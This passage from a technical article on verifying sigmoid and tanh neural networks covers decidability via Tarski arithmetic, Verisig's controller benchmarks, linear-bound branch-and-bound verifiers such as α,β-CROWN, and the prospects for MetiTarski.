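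This covers statements whose only quantifier is "there is", whereas Tarski's question allows any arrangement of quantifiers. Every formula with exponentials has an equivalent that uses only "there is", but Isac and colleagues know of no way to compute it from an arbitrary formula. They therefore replace e^x with e^(1/(1 + x²)). Macintyre and Wilkie had shown that an algorithm can find the equivalent for formulas with this function, and that deciding those formulas would settle the full theory.

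Isac and colleagues' proof needs NLReLU, and they leave its removal to future work. A different construction suggests that sigmoids are enough. If a = tanh p and b = tanh q, then tanh(p + q) = (a + b)/(1 + ab). Fix b = 1/2 and call the result c. A short calculation gives

3/(2 + a) = 2 − c,

so linear conditions on tanh neurons can express the reciprocal of any number between 1 and 3. Because 1/w − 1/(w + 1) = 1/(w² + w), taking another reciprocal gives w² for w between 1 and 2, and squares give products, at least within a bounded range. Writing each real number as a quotient of two bounded ones removes that limit. Finally, w = 1/(1 + x²) always lies between 0 and 1, and a second-layer neuron with output σ(w) = E/(1 + E) determines E = e^w, which is the function Macintyre and Wilkie need.

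Since tanh is a rescaled sigmoid, this would reduce Tarski's question to sigmoid networks with two hidden layers, if the conditions can involve the outputs of both layers. This is again a deduction and goes further than the published theorem. It is consistent with the cases above, because each use of e^w needs its own second-layer neuron, and the unconditional procedure with s outermost allows only one such neuron.

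Known complexity results also differ for exact and approximate verification. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) cites theorems by Wurm that exact verification is ∃R-hard for several activation functions, including arctangent and the exponential. An ∃R-hard problem is at least as hard as deciding the sentences of Tarski arithmetic whose only quantifier is "there is". A robust variant of the verification problem is NP-complete for a broad class of activation functions that includes the sigmoid and tanh. For NP-complete problems, an algorithm can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case.

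To connect verification with such approximate problems, Isac and colleagues build the property into the network. Two conditions y ≥ 0 and z ≥ 0 both hold exactly when

−ReLU(−y) − ReLU(−z) ≥ 0,

so two extra ReLU neurons replace a pair of conditions by one. Repeating such steps turns any combination of linear conditions into the question of whether a single output can reach 0. Negated conditions need one additional input, a small positive number. The enlarged network grows only in proportion to the original network and the property, and its single output is a natural place to allow an error.

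### Verisig's controllers

There seems to be no published run of REDLOG, Mathematica's exact solver or MetiTarski on a sigmoid network, although one could have been missed because the literature is scattered. In 2023, Isac and colleagues knew of no algorithm guaranteed to stop with a correct answer on networks with smooth activation functions. Reported network sizes and running times therefore come from programs that approximate.

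*Verisig* is an early example, based on the fact that the sigmoid solves a simple differential equation. For a neuron with argument x, let g(t) = σ(tx). Then g starts at 1/2 when t = 0, follows g′ = x·g(1 − g), and reaches σ(x) at t = 1. A network with several layers becomes a hybrid system with one such phase per layer. The program Flow* then computes a region that contains every possible trajectory, so any proof based on it is valid. But the region may be larger than necessary, so a failed proof doesn't show that the property is false.

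The 2018 version verified two controllers together with the systems they control:

| Controlled system | Hidden layers | Starting regions verified | Time per verified region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 2 layers of 16 sigmoid neurons | 12 of 13 | 465 to 1,424 seconds |
| Quadrotor | 2 layers of 20 tanh neurons | 16 of 16 | 647 to 3,534 seconds |

Mountain Car is a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine must first drive up the opposite slope to gain momentum. The researchers wanted to prove that the car reaches its goal with a reward of at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. Flow* could not prove this for the whole range at once, because the controller behaves very differently at the two ends, so they cut the range into 13 intervals. The proof failed only between −0.6 and −0.59, where the property is false, since a simulated run from −0.6 earned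 a reward of 88. For the quadrotor, the proof shows that it stays within 0.32 metres of its planned path.

These times cover whole runs of the controlled system. A Mountain Car run takes around 100 steps, and the controller has 32 sigmoids and a final tanh. An exact formula for 100 steps would contain about 3,300 activation functions, plus a cosine in every step for the shape of the hill. Even for a single step, the 16 neurons in the controller's second layer are too many for the argument with one exponential.

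A separate test measured how running time grows with the size of the network alone, using 2 to 10 layers of 16 to 128 neurons each. *Verisig*'s running time increased linearly with the number of layers. An alternative method, which replaced each sigmoid with about 100 straight-line pieces and passed the result to an optimization program, was faster for small or shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with depth.

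### Linear bounds and splitting

Most current verifiers bound each neuron's output between two straight lines instead of solving differential equations. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the 2026 verification competition, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). It supports sigmoid, tanh and many other functions, and runs on graphics processors.

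*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains for CROWN, one of the verifier's predecessors, that the sigmoid is convex for negative arguments and concave for positive ones, so tangents provide bounds. Where the sigmoid is concave, any tangent lies above the curve, and any chord lies below it between the chord's endpoints. The program substitutes these lines layer by layer until it has a bound that is linear in the inputs. The extreme value of that bound on a box is easy to compute.

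The network h = σ(y₁ + y₂) − σ(y₁ − y₂ + 1) on the unit square shows how well this can work. Both arguments lie between 0 and 2. For an upper bound on h, we can bound the first sigmoid from above by its tangent at 1 and the second from below by its chord from 0 to 2. The result is

h ≤ −0.1560 + 0.0062·y₁ + 0.3870·y₂,

which is at most about 0.237 on the square. One pass of simple arithmetic therefore proves h < 1/4, a property that earlier took an elimination and the comparison of e with 3.

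Proving the tighter guarantee h < 0.2311 also requires branch and bound, in which the program splits the problem into parts and computes new lines for each. If we cut the square at y₁ = 1/2, the chord on the left half only has to run from 0 to 1.5. The bound for that half drops to σ(1) − 1/2, about 0.23106. This is the exact maximum of h, because the tangent and the chord both touch the curve at the critical input (0, 1). On the right half, a tangent at 1.5 gives a bound of about 0.195. A single split is therefore enough to prove the guarantee, even though it holds by a margin of only 0.00004.

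In larger networks, the program has to choose where to split. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GenBaB, the part of α,β-CROWN that does this for curved activation functions. GenBaB splits the range of a neuron's argument rather than the range of an input. Before verification starts, it computes a table of splitting points, chosen to minimize the area between the upper and lower lines. During the search, it estimates how much each possible split would improve the final bound and picks a promising neuron. It discards a part as soon as the bound proves the property there, and stops when no parts remain or time runs out.

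Shi and colleagues tested sigmoid and tanh networks as well as larger architectures, including vision transformers. They report the biggest gains for strongly curved functions. On a network with sine activation, described as 4 × 100, splitting raised the share of verified cases from 4% to 60%. To give a sense of the time involved, the 2026 competition allowed at most six hours per benchmark, for example 100 cases of 3.6 minutes each.

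*Closing the Loop* (2026) applies the same approach to systems with neural network controllers, which *Verisig* also studies. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that verifiers typically split neurons with piecewise-linear activation functions, although splitting has also worked for neurons with general activation functions.

A ReLU neuron is exactly linear on each side of 0, so finitely many splits remove all the approximation, but a sigmoid stays curved on every interval, however short. The earlier guarantee σ(y + 1) + σ(−y − 1) ≤ 1 holds with equality for every y. On any interval, the upper lines for the two neurons add up to more than 1 somewhere, because a tangent and a chord of the same curved piece cannot coincide. Splitting reduces this excess but never removes it, so the search continues until the time limit. The exact one-layer method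 writes the two outputs as w/(1 + w) and 1/(1 + w), with w = e^(y + 1), and their sum simplifies to 1.

Given enough time and precision, branch and bound can thus prove any guarantee that holds with some margin on a bounded region. It can also find counterexamples when a guarantee clearly fails, so only borderline cases remain undecided.

Rounding adds another limitation. Ladner and colleagues observe that many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, whereas the program that checks their counterexamples computes with finite precision. In 2026, the organizers began requiring a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. A counterexample whose output misses the specified condition by at most 10^(−4) still receives full points, but the organizers do not use it to penalize a tool that claims the opposite.

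For example, a tool checking the guarantee h < 0.2311 could report a violation and submit the input (0, 1), where h is about 0.23106. This value is only 0.00004 short of a violation, so the answer would earn full points even though the guarantee is true. An exact procedure would reject the supposed counterexample.

### Could MetiTarski handle a network?

MetiTarski's rational bounds follow the sigmoid more closely than straight lines do. The most similar published method for networks, in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (2022), encloses sigmoid and tanh in regions between straight lines. Where MetiTarski calls a decision procedure, this method uses the Positivstellensatz, a theorem that gives an algebraic condition for a system of polynomial constraints to have no solution.

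MetiTarski looks able to handle a network with one or two inputs and a few neurons. For instance, the guarantee h < 1/4 has two variables, a comfortable margin and arguments between 0 and 2, where the available bounds are accurate.

Two full layers make the problem much larger. If we replace every exponential in a Mountain Car controller with the continued fraction of degree 3, each first-layer sigmoid has a quadratic denominator, and a common denominator for all 16 has degree 32. Inserting these expressions into the second layer and combining its 16 neurons produces a common denominator of degree 1,088 in two variables. We could instead keep the 32 neuron outputs as separate variables. This keeps the degrees low but gives 34 variables, including the two inputs, and the largest problem MetiTarski is known to have solved had nine variables.
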